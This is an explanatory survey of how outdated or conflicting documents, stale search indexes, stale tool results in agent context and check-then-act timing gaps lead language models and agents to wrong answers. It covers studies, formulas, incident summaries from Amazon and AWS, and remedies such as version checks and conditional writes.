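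A model's memory can also interfere with how it reads a document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced some of the real names in documents with invented ones and asked questions that required reasoning about the text. Accuracy fell as the share of invented names rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and smaller models showed this pattern. One explanation is that the partly renamed documents contradicted what the models knew about the remaining real names. Even a correct document can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which happened on 5.5% of the items in *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on documents that change over time.

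### How much authority a source should have

A model therefore needs a way to decide how far a document should change its answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a rule for this in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*. They studied models that could run Python code or search Wikipedia, but the mathematics applies to any outside source.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer before it consults the source, and q the probability it would give if it relied on the source completely. A number λ between 0 and 1, the source's authority, sets how far the model moves from p towards q. Zhao and colleagues chose the revised probability r that stays as close as possible to both beliefs, giving weight 1 − λ to the model's own and λ to the source's. With a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the solution is

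r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1 − λ) × [q/(1 − q)]^λ.

The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of the correct answer, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

revised belief = own belief + authority × (source's belief − own belief),

where every belief is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds.

Suppose the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 90%, the source supports it at 80%, and the source's authority is one half. The odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. With an authority of one half, the combined odds are the square root of their product, √(9 × 4) = 6, or a probability of about 86%. Consulting the source has therefore lowered the probability of the correct answer. If the model starts at 50%, the combined odds are √(1 × 4) = 2, and the probability rises to about 67%.

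The rule can lower the model's belief in the correct answer even when the source favours that answer, because it averages the two beliefs. If the source were independent evidence, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds, giving 36 to 1, or 97%. But the source isn't independent of q, which already includes its effect on the model, along with any misreading.

A source gives better support on some occasions than on others. Let M be its log-odds for the correct answer on a given occasion, E[M] the average, and η the model's own log-odds. Zhao and colleagues penalised the revised belief by −log r, which is small when the correct answer gets a high probability and grows quickly as that probability approaches zero. The average penalty is

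L(λ) = E[log(1 + e^(−z))], with z = (1 − λ)η + λM.

At λ = 0 the slope of the penalty is −(1 − p)(E[M] − η). The second derivative is never negative, so if the penalty starts out flat or rising, it cannot fall below its starting value. This proves the theorem that the best authority is zero if η is at least E[M], and that some small positive authority reduces the penalty if η is below E[M].

In the example, with natural logarithms and a source that always gives 80%, E[M] is 1.39. A model at 90% has η = 2.20 and a slope of about +0.08, so giving the source any authority does harm. At 50%, η is 0 and the slope is −0.69, so the source helps.

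The theorem applies to a policy that sets the source's authority before the source replies, so it doesn't rule out trusting a particular document that turns out to be good. A bigger limit is that the rule depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which nobody knows at run time. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong answer assigns at most 10% to the correct one and should probably rely on the source, but its confidence doesn't distinguish it from a model that is 90% sure of the correct answer.

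### Evidence from flipped answers and reworded clues

Zhao and colleagues knew the correct answers in their experiment, so they could check where the damage occurred. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics, and measured the probability of each option before and after each tool result. They estimated the source's expected support from the results of similar cases.

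For the main model Zhao and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Coder-30B, 15.2% of tool results turned a correct answer into a wrong one when the model's own belief exceeded the source's expected support, compared with 0.5% in the other cases. Part of this difference arises because only an answer that starts out correct can flip to wrong, and the cases above the threshold tend to start with more probability on the correct answer. To account for this, they shuffled the changes in log-odds among questions of similar difficulty from the same benchmark. In the shuffled data, 10.2% of the cases above the threshold fell from over 50% to under 50% on the correct answer, compared with 15.3% in the real data. The effect therefore remains after this adjustment, but it is much smaller than the thirtyfold difference in the raw rates.

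This can happen even when the tool is right. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The model put 99% on the correct option, which listed two equivalent answers, 98,770 and C(85,3). Python confirmed that both were right, but the model then switched to an option that gave only 98,770.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the wording around a clue changes how much it influences a model. They took questions on which a tool result had misled Qwen3-Coder-30B, and people condensed the misleading information into a short false clue. They then presented the same clue in four ways, using only questions that each model confidently got right without the clue. The table shows how often the clue changed the answer.

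| How the prompt introduced the clue | Qwen3-Coder-30B (%) | Nvidia's 30B model (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As something the model's earlier reasoning may have overlooked | 78.6 | 44.1 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| As a report from an external tool | 77.0 | 51.9 | 20.5 | 49.8 |
| As additional reference information | 63.7 | 26.8 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| As a tool report, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 37.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 19.1 |

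Since the clue's content stayed the same, the wording must account for the differences. Without a clue, the same wordings changed at most 9.8% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's answers. The rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary use because the questions came from cases where a model had already made an error. Every clue was false, so the experiment can't show how many correct clues the warning would have made models reject.

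### Choosing without knowing which source is right

The probability of the correct answer is unknown in a working system, so the system needs a substitute it can measure. Zhao and colleagues used certainty as the substitute in a controller called CASE (conflict-aware asymmetric expansion).

1. The model answers the question once with tools and once without.
2. CASE measures how concentrated each final set of probabilities is. The certainty is c = 1 − H/log n, where H is the entropy (a measure of spread) and n is the number of options. It is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equal.
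3. Each answer receives a vote equal to its certainty.
4. If the answers with and without tools disagree, CASE runs the model again on the side with the weaker vote. If they agree by too small a margin, it adds a run to the side with the smaller lead.
5. It stops when the two sides agree by a large enough margin, or when the side it wants to sample has used up its runs.

Suppose there are four options. The run with tools splits its probability evenly between two of them, so its certainty is 0.5. The run without tools puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others, so its certainty is 0.88. With one run of each kind, CASE picks the more certain answer, which here is the one from the run without tools.

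In that simplest form, CASE raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 53.6% for choosing at random when the two runs disagreed. The other two models gained 2.0 and 2.5 points. When only one answer was right, CASE chose it 60–81% of the time if it was the answer without tools and 51–71% of the time if it was the answer with tools, depending on the model. CASE cannot help when both answers are wrong, as they were in over 40% of disagreements, and it will keep a wrong answer when the model's confidence in it is very high.

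A model can also use the documents' track record. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) shows that any fixed policy will do badly on some collections of documents. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, a model that always follows the documents averages 2f − 1, where f is the share of documents that are right. A model that always answers from memory and is right 70% of the time averages 0.4 whatever the documents are like, so following the documents is better only when f is above 0.7.

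When a document and the model's memory disagree, Pham and Tran apply Bayes' rule:

odds that the document is right and not memory = prior odds × strength of the evidence.

The prior odds come from how often the document and the model's memory have each been right in past conflicts. Suppose the document was right twice as often, giving odds of 2 to 1 in its favour. But this document covers a different year from the question, and such a mismatch is four times as common when memory is right as when the document is right. The odds become 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2, which favours memory.

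The size of the disagreement between a document and the model's memory doesn't show which is wrong, because it is the same in either case. A method called AdaCAD nevertheless gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on questions the model could answer correctly from memory, supplying wrong facts each time. The model answered 69.7% of the questions wrongly with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% with an ordinary prompt, where it mostly abstained.

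The paper's own system first has the model write down what it knows about each fact in the context. With this step alone, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy with wrong facts in the prompt rose from 8.2% to 67.0% on questions it could answer from memory. A small trained model then weighs the candidate answers using the share of documents expected to be right, and answers only if one candidate has a probability above one half. When a quarter of the contexts were right, the system scored 25.8 points higher than the best fixed method (the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). That advantage disappeared as the share of correct contexts approached 100%.

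In these tests the experimenters told the system the true share of correct documents. The operator of a real system would have to estimate it, for example by checking a sample of retrieved documents by hand, and update the estimate as the collection changed. The method also depends on the model knowing something useful. On questions about housing law, where Qwen3.5-35B's own answers were mostly wrong, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the same model simply reading the documents. Raising the expected share of correct documents to 99% increased the system's score to 8.8.

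## Outdated documents in the search index

An outdated document is harder to catch than an irrelevant one because it is about the right subject and was once true. Suppose the warehouse's returns policy changes from 30 days to 60, and the document collection keeps both versions. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same change as an example and points out that both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the similarity score does not show which one is current.

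Rerankers could in principle take dates into account. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of them on questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one Wikipedia passage that contained the current fact and fifty that did not, all labelled with their dates. The rerankers tended to rank older, more detailed passages higher. At least 84% of the passages they ranked above the correct one were outdated, though that share also depends on how many of the fifty were outdated.

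### Two delays

A search system can return old information because nobody has updated the document, or because the index still holds a copy from before the update. Most systems copy documents into the index in advance and refresh the copies at intervals. If a manager changes the 30-day rule in the returns policy on Monday and the system next copies the page on Sunday, the index is out of date for six days. If the manager announces the change at a meeting but never edits the page, every new copy will still contain the 30-day rule.

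Research on web crawlers, the programs that copy pages for search engines, provides a formula for the delay in the index. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, call a copy fresh when it matches the original. They assume that a page changes at random, at an average rate of λ changes per day, and that each change is independent of the others. The probability that nothing has changed t days after a refresh is then e^(−λt). Averaging this over a refresh interval of I days gives

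average share of time fresh = (1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI).

For a page that changes about once every 30 days, λ is 1/30. With a monthly refresh, λI is 1 and the copy is fresh 63% of the time. A weekly refresh lowers λI to 7/30 and raises that share to 89%.

| Page changes on average | Refreshed daily | Refreshed weekly | Refreshed every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 63% | 14% | 3% |
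| Once in 30 days | 98% | 89% | 63% |
| Once a year | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

If a search index refreshes a page as often as the page changes on average, its copy is current only 63% of the time. The copy is outdated from each change until the next refresh, and some intervals between refreshes contain several changes while others contain none.

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of random changes by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. But the formula can be badly wrong for pages that change on a schedule. If a price list changes on the first of every month, a copy made on the second of each month is fresh about 97% of the time, while one made on the last day is fresh only about 3% of the time.

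Cho and Garcia-Molina also asked how a crawler should divide a limited number of refreshes. If five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five refreshes a day in total, the plan that keeps the most copies fresh never refreshes the fastest-changing page. A new copy of that page would soon be out of date again, so the refresh does more good on another page. Using the change rates from their web data, they estimated that refreshing pages in proportion to how often they change would keep only 12% of a large collection fresh, compared with 57% for refreshing every page equally often and 62% for the best plan.

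### Amazon's outdated wiki

Copying documents into the search index more often does not help when the originals are out of date. In March 2026, after several outages of its shopping website and app, Amazon said that one of them involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company blamed the outage on its own systems rather than on AI, saying they had let a user's error spread too far. It also said that AI-written code played no part in any of the outages and that it had since updated its internal guidance.

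*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, summarised press reports of a wider problem. The *Financial Times* reported four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. It also reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this line disappeared before the meeting the document was written for. According to CNBC, a senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

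Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one incident involved AI tools and denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use them. Amazon does not say which outage involved the wiki, so there is no basis for linking the wiki to the six-hour failure. By Amazon's account, though, there was a person between the AI tool and the website, and that person still followed the outdated advice.

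### What an outdated passage does to the answer

Ordinary search returns outdated documents about as readily as current ones. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues measured this in *HoH* (2025), using monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. A program found the sentences that changed between copies, and a small language model discarded edits that changed no facts. Larger models then wrote a question about each remaining change, with both the current and the outdated answer. The result was 96,124 questions and a search engine that held both current and older versions of the articles.

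With ordinary keyword ranking, the first five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

Ouyang and colleagues then compared outdated passages with merely distracting ones, which resemble the question but do not answer it. Every prompt contained a passage with the current answer, along with either six distracting passages or five distracting passages and one outdated one. Each response was a correct answer, a wrong answer or a statement that the model was unsure.

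| Model | Correct, six distracting (%) | Correct, one outdated and five distracting (%) | Wrong, six distracting (%) | Wrong, one outdated and five distracting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6 | 79.8 | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9 | 70.0 | 6.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9 | 54.3 | 4.6 | 20.9 |

Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points and more than tripled the number of wrong answers, even though the prompt included the current date, the date of every passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

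The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order differed between models. Llama 3.1 70B was correct 86.2% of the time with the newest passage first and 73.2% with the oldest first. Qwen 2.5 7B was correct 60.4% of the time with the oldest first and 37.9% with the newest first.

These models date from 2024, and the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, which makes them unusually hard to tell from the current ones. Newer models still have the problem. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where official guidance had been reversed or narrowed. One was the advice to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, but got 74 of those wrong after reading a single outdated recommendation.

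GPT-5.5 was partly following instructions, because the prompt in that test included a direction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. Without that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B still changed 30% of its correct answers when given outdated medical documents, and Qwen 2.5 7B changed 37%.

### Current pages that the model never opens

A model can also fail to read the current page when a search returns it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this with facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported cutoff for the models' training data. In one experiment, they asked models to check 50 claims that a footballer or basketball player belonged to a club they had left. The model received ten search results with short extracts and could open the pages. In a second condition, the prompt already contained the player's current Wikipedia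 page.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim when it had to find the page | Accepted it with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma did not open any pages in its 14 failures. The extracts alone were a poor guide, since they included the current club for 72% of the players in the main study and the former club for 70%. Putting the page in the prompt also removed the competing search results, so reading the page may not account for all of the improvement. Qwen3 8B still made eight errors with the page in the prompt.

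Across all kinds of fact and all seven model setups in the study, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those where the model opened a page and cited it. Sport was the worst area. Across all subjects, models with search answered direct questions, such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?", correctly 86–95% of the time.

In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's website for his name, opened none of the 18 results, and answered that he was, linking to an old article on the site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The article may not have been neglected, because companies don't normally rewrite old announcements when an executive leaves.

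### Showing dates and weighting by age

Giving the model a document's date is often not enough for it to recognize outdated advice. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old recommendation twice, changing only the date of the question so that the recommendation still applied the first time but not the second. Llama 3.1 70B correctly switched from the old answer to the new one in only 7 of 50 cases, and Qwen 2.5 72B in 6. When a small table in the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, both models switched in all 50. A publication date doesn't establish whether a recommendation is still in force, because recommendations can last ten years or lapse within one.

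Search systems can also use dates before the model receives anything, by ranking older documents lower. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, gives a typical formula:

score = α × cosine similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age/h).

Here α is the weight given to similarity, and h is the half-life, in days, of the bonus for being new. Grofsky's defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days.

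Suppose the old returns policy is a year old and has a similarity of 0.90 to the question, while the new one is ten days old and has a similarity of 0.88. The old policy scores 0.63 and the new one 0.80, so the new one ranks first, as it should. Now suppose someone asks about the weight limit for shelf 4. The safety manual is five years old but still correct, and its similarity is 0.90, so it also scores 0.63. Yesterday's memo about repainting the shelves has a similarity of 0.55, but it scores 0.67 and ranks above the manual.

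An and colleagues measured this side effect using a ranking score from 0 to 100. TempRALM, an age-weighting method, raised the score from 62 to 78 on questions about changing facts but lowered it from 61 to 40 on questions about facts that stay the same. Rerankers that take written instructions offer a better compromise. After the researchers searched for better wording, a reranker given one of the instructions scored 78 on the changing facts and still scored 61 on the others.

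The right half-life also depends on the subject. In *Chronofy* (2026), the best decay rate ranged from zero for stable medical diagnoses to very fast for political events. In a large set of login records, Grofsky's default settings never ranked the newest relevant item in the top ten, although settings tuned to those records always did.

All of these methods need correct dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that gave equal weight to similarity and recency, with a small bonus for text that mentioned a replacement. With accurate dates, it lowered by 4.6 to 10 points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. With incorrect dates, it never chose the current document. Even an accurate date can mislead if it records the wrong event. One method tested in *When Old Facts Return* (2026) sorts passages by when the system added them, so an old page that the system adds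 again would count as new.

### Marking versions and asking the source directly

Sometimes the older document is the right one. PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, added a setting called "bias" to one of its components in version 2.1. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked about this setting in version 2.0. A standard search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because all the later pages describe the setting and the 2.0 page does not. Ranking newer documents higher would make this error worse.

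Their system labels every chunk with its document and version, works out which version the question is about, and searches only that version. On 869 questions about software documentation, this raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points, depending on the language model. The system stores these labels in a network of linked documents, but an ordinary filter on the same labels did about as well (85.5% compared with 86.1%).

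Labels don't help much with a question such as "When was this feature added?", because the answer depends on the difference between two versions and may not be stated in either. Stuhlmann and colleagues therefore had the system compare consecutive versions in advance and store the differences as searchable text. With GPT-5.4 mini, this raised accuracy on such questions from 59% to 86%.

Version numbers can't replace dates, since Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day. Labels also don't help when nobody has written down a change. A wiki page that wasn't edited after the change would still be labeled "current version" and pass the filter, so someone has to review such pages or give them an expiry date.

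For facts that change within hours, such as stock levels or prices, the system can skip the index and query the source when the question arrives. This follows from Cho and Garcia-Molina's result that refreshing copies of the fastest-changing pages can waste effort. Live queries take time and cost money, so many systems save the results for reuse, but saved results can also become outdated. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) proposes estimating the probability that a saved result is out of date, based on the question and how often the site changes, and reusing the result only if that risk is low enough. Even a live result that isn't saved for reuse can go stale while it remains in an agent's context.

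## Tool results that go stale during a task

A tool result usually stays in an agent's context for the rest of the task, even if its source changes. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for this design. If new text is added only at the end of the context, the system can reuse the computation it has already done on everything before it.

Liu and colleagues call a result in the context stale if a fresh read would now return something different. A value that was wrong from the start and hasn't changed is therefore not stale.

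In one example, an agent maintains an online shop. It reads a settings file that gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent relies on the earlier reading and wrongly says no. The same stale result would have done no harm for an order of 120, which qualifies under either threshold.

### Updating the context

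Liu and colleagues built Concord, a program that records which file each tool result came from. When a file changes, Concord finds the results that came from the changed part. After a small edit, it replaces the old text in the agent's context. After a large edit, it removes the old result and tells the agent to read the file again.

They tested Concord on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia passages. For each question, they saved the passages as files and altered at least one of the necessary facts, such as a year or a name. As soon as the agent had read the altered text, a program restored the original file, but the altered version remained in the agent's context. The agent could search and reread the files at any time, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the original facts.

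The experiment compared four ways of handling the change. In the first, the software did nothing. In the second, it added a line to the next tool result naming the changed file. In the third, it offered a tool showing the old and new text side by side (a "diff") and blocked the agent from answering until it had viewed the latest changes. The fourth was Concord. A control run used the original files throughout. The table shows correct answers out of 40, with tokens used in brackets.

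| What the software did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 (590,000) | 15 (409,000) | 24 (563,000) |
| Alert naming the file | 26 (610,000) | 23 (431,000) | 31 (621,000) |
| Required diff | 36 (1,079,000) | 31 (663,000) | 38 (903,000) |
| Updated the context (Concord) | 40 (503,000) | 40 (390,000) | 40 (525,000) |
| Control, no change | 40 (285,000) | 40 (220,000) | 40 (411,000) |

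The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to read the file again. In GLM 5.2's runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it did so after an alert, and in only 6 of the other 22. The required diff worked better but was expensive, partly because agents often called the tool more than once. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the diff, and it also used fewer than doing nothing. (A token count may understate Concord's cost, though, since changing text early in the context means that the system has to recompute what follows.)

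Concord's perfect score on 40 constructed tasks may not carry over to other settings. In every task, a fact the agent needed changed immediately after the agent read it, and all the sources were local files. The prototype detects only edits made through one particular editing tool, so it would miss changes made by any other program. It also corrects the tool result but not what the agent has already concluded from it. If the agent has written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" into its plan, that line remains after Concord corrects the threshold.

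### Judging how much time has passed

Software often can't monitor the source for changes because it belongs to someone else, so an agent that looked up a flight price an hour ago has to decide whether to look again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make this decision as people would.

The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, ranging from things that rarely change, such as an airline's baggage rules, to things that change within seconds, such as a stock market's order book. They used these to produce 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already called a tool and the user then asked a question that the earlier result could answer. Each conversation had three versions, with different delays before the last question. The delays were around three minutes, three days and three months for the baggage rules, and around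 three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the order book. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

Their measure gives equal weight to the two kinds of case:

alignment = ½ × (share of "call again" cases where the model called + share of "answer directly" cases where it didn't).

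A model that always calls the tool scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps on the messages, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, even when people thought a new call was pointless.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the delays were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp, which supports the idea that these models overlook the time. Stating the elapsed time ("2 minutes passed") improved the scores of a few models by at most 4 points.

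A general reminder to be aware of the time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on people's choices worked much better. It greatly improved five small models, even on scenarios they had not been trained on. However, the test measures agreement with human judgement, and people can also be wrong about how quickly something changes.

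These models are old, but newer ones still have trouble with timing, although the evidence comes from a different kind of task. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks in a simulated home with timing requirements, such as letting a device run for a set time and then checking the room again. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex met them on 8 with each of two models, but 15 tasks are too few to rank the systems.

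### Continuing with an outdated plan

An agent can also receive evidence of a change and carry on as before. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 227 tasks in which a change partway through makes the obvious plan fail. In one, prices shift while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. In others, the change makes the task impossible, and the agent should tell the user so. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 35.4% of the tasks.

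Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that a dominant error was "stale-state execution". The agent kept to the plan it had made before the change and repeated the same tool calls with nearly the same inputs, such as retrying a route after a road had closed. In STT-Arena the original plan visibly breaks down, for example because a tool returns an error, whereas an agent in the first condition of the Concord experiment had no sign that anything had changed. Some agents noticed the problem but misread it, treating a ban as a typing mistake. Others changed their plan but never checked whether the new one had worked. The paper doesn't give the share of failures due to each error, so the 35.4% can't be read as a measure of staleness alone. But the researchers also tested four models without the mid-task changes, and all four did better.

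Hui and colleagues had a language model edit successful runs so that the agent diagnosed the failure, checked the current state before continuing and verified the result at the end. Training that included these edited runs raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10.6% to 25.1%. Training on the unedited runs raised it to 23.1%, so the editing added little accuracy, but it cut the average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3.

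*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) makes some commands invalid during a task and counts how often the agent still calls them. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 of these outdated calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. One failed call may be the only way to discover the change, so a count near one is not bad. A low count can also mean that the agent gave up. In a harder version of the test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer outdated calls because they ended the task early.

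### The gap between checking and acting

Even an agent that checks at the right time can act on old information if the source changes between the check and the action. Suppose an agent sees that a meeting room is free at three o'clock, but someone else books the room before the agent does. The agent's check was correct, but its booking creates a conflict. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error.

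Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the error so that any outside process can cause it, including a colleague who happens to change something between two steps, although security researchers usually study it as something an attacker can exploit. They examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks that take at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later step relied on data that an earlier step had read and that could have changed since. This count doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

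The risk grows with the length of the gap. In Lilienthal and Hong's tests on the messaging service Slack, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the first call and the second, mostly while the model processed the first result. Combining the two calls into a single tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. If a record changes at random once a minute on average, the formula used earlier for search indexes gives a 2.8% chance of a change within 1.70 seconds and 0.12% within 0.07 seconds. If an agent works for five minutes between reading the record and writing to it, the chance is over 99%.

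The same mistake occurs in conventional software, sometimes with serious results. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, failed in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to ordinary automation that manages DNS, the directory that translates internet names into network addresses. One program regularly produced new plans for the directory, and three copies of a second program, called Enactors, applied them.

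1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, so the Enactor began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan there with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now the result of that check was out of date.
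4. The other Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. This removed every network address for the service.

The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to intervene. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB for almost three hours, and problems in other AWS services that depended on it lasted into the next afternoon. The Enactors used transactions, which stopped two of them from mixing up their changes to the same address but evidently did not stop an old plan from replacing a newer one. Comparing the plans' ages as part of each update would have prevented that.

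### Reading again just before acting

The simplest remedy is to repeat the read just before acting. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real database with sixteen kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In one test, sixteen other programs changed records at random moments while agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. When most of the changes were harmful, 66% of the writes that relied on the first read were unsafe. With a second read and check just before the write, at most 0.2% were unsafe in any setting tested.

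A second read shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed before the write, but doesn't eliminate it. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately placed each change between the final check and the write, checking again gave no protection.

Re-reading can also disrupt a task that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, studied this with a small model, Qwen3-14B, doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. They paused each run, copied it, and let one copy look around again while the other continued. In 106 tasks where the agent had received an observation two steps out of date, looking again turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observation was correct, looking again turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. The net gain of 7 tasks and net loss of 4 are small enough to be chance,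 but the individual counts show that looking again can do harm.

In a follow-up test on a separate set of tasks, looking again rescued ten in which the agent was relying on outdated observations. When Xiao and colleagues had the agent look again but hid what it saw, eight of the same ten still succeeded. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the new information, and may have come from the interruption itself. They also trained a simple program to predict when looking again would help. Over 300 runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 tasks and ruining 2, and it never made the agent look again when the observation was correct.

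### Version numbers and conditional writes

To close the gap completely, the system has to check and write in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Systems usually do this by giving each file or record a version number that goes up by one with every change. A conditional write then takes effect only if the version is still the one the writer read. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that applies this method to agents that share a set of files.

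Suppose two agents are working on the shop's settings file. Agent A has to lower the free-shipping threshold to 50, and agent B has to extend the returns period to 60 days.

1. Both agents read the file. It is at version 7 and contains "threshold 100, returns 30 days".
2. Agent A submits "threshold 50, returns 30 days", based on version 7. The file is still at version 7, so the system saves the change and raises the number to 8.
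3. Agent B submits "threshold 100, returns 60 days", also based on version 7. The file is now at version 8, so the system rejects the write. Without this check, agent B would have undone agent A's change without either of them noticing.
4. Along with the rejection, agent B receives the current text and a note of what changed.
5. Agent B submits "threshold 50, returns 60 days", based on version 8. The system saves it as version 9.

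Some agent software already has a simple form of this check. If a file has changed since the agent read it, the file-editing tool in *Orchestral AI* (2026) rejects the edit with the message "File Modified Since Read" and an instruction to read the file again.

STORM goes further and rejects a write if any file the agent has read has changed since, because the new text may depend on those files. After a rejection, it briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. Across a set of programming projects, four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. Agents that worked in separate copies and merged them at the end passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. But STORM cost about twice as much per point of overall test score as the single agent. With the other two models in the study,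 a single agent had a slightly higher average per project, though STORM passed more tests in total.

Version checks also reject many harmless writes. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent about to publish a dataset that has passed its quality check. If someone adds an audit note to the record, the version number goes up and the system blocks the agent, just as it would if the data had since failed the check and the block were necessary. A more precise method checks the facts that matter as part of the write, for example "publish only if the quality check status is still 'passed'". The table compares the methods when every change fell at the worst moment. About 45% of the attempts involved a harmful change.

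| Method | Attempts that ended in an unsafe write (%) | Harmless changes that blocked the write (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5 | 0 |
| Read again, check, then write | 45.5 | 0 |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | 0 | 80 |
| Write only if the required facts still hold | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0 | 0 |

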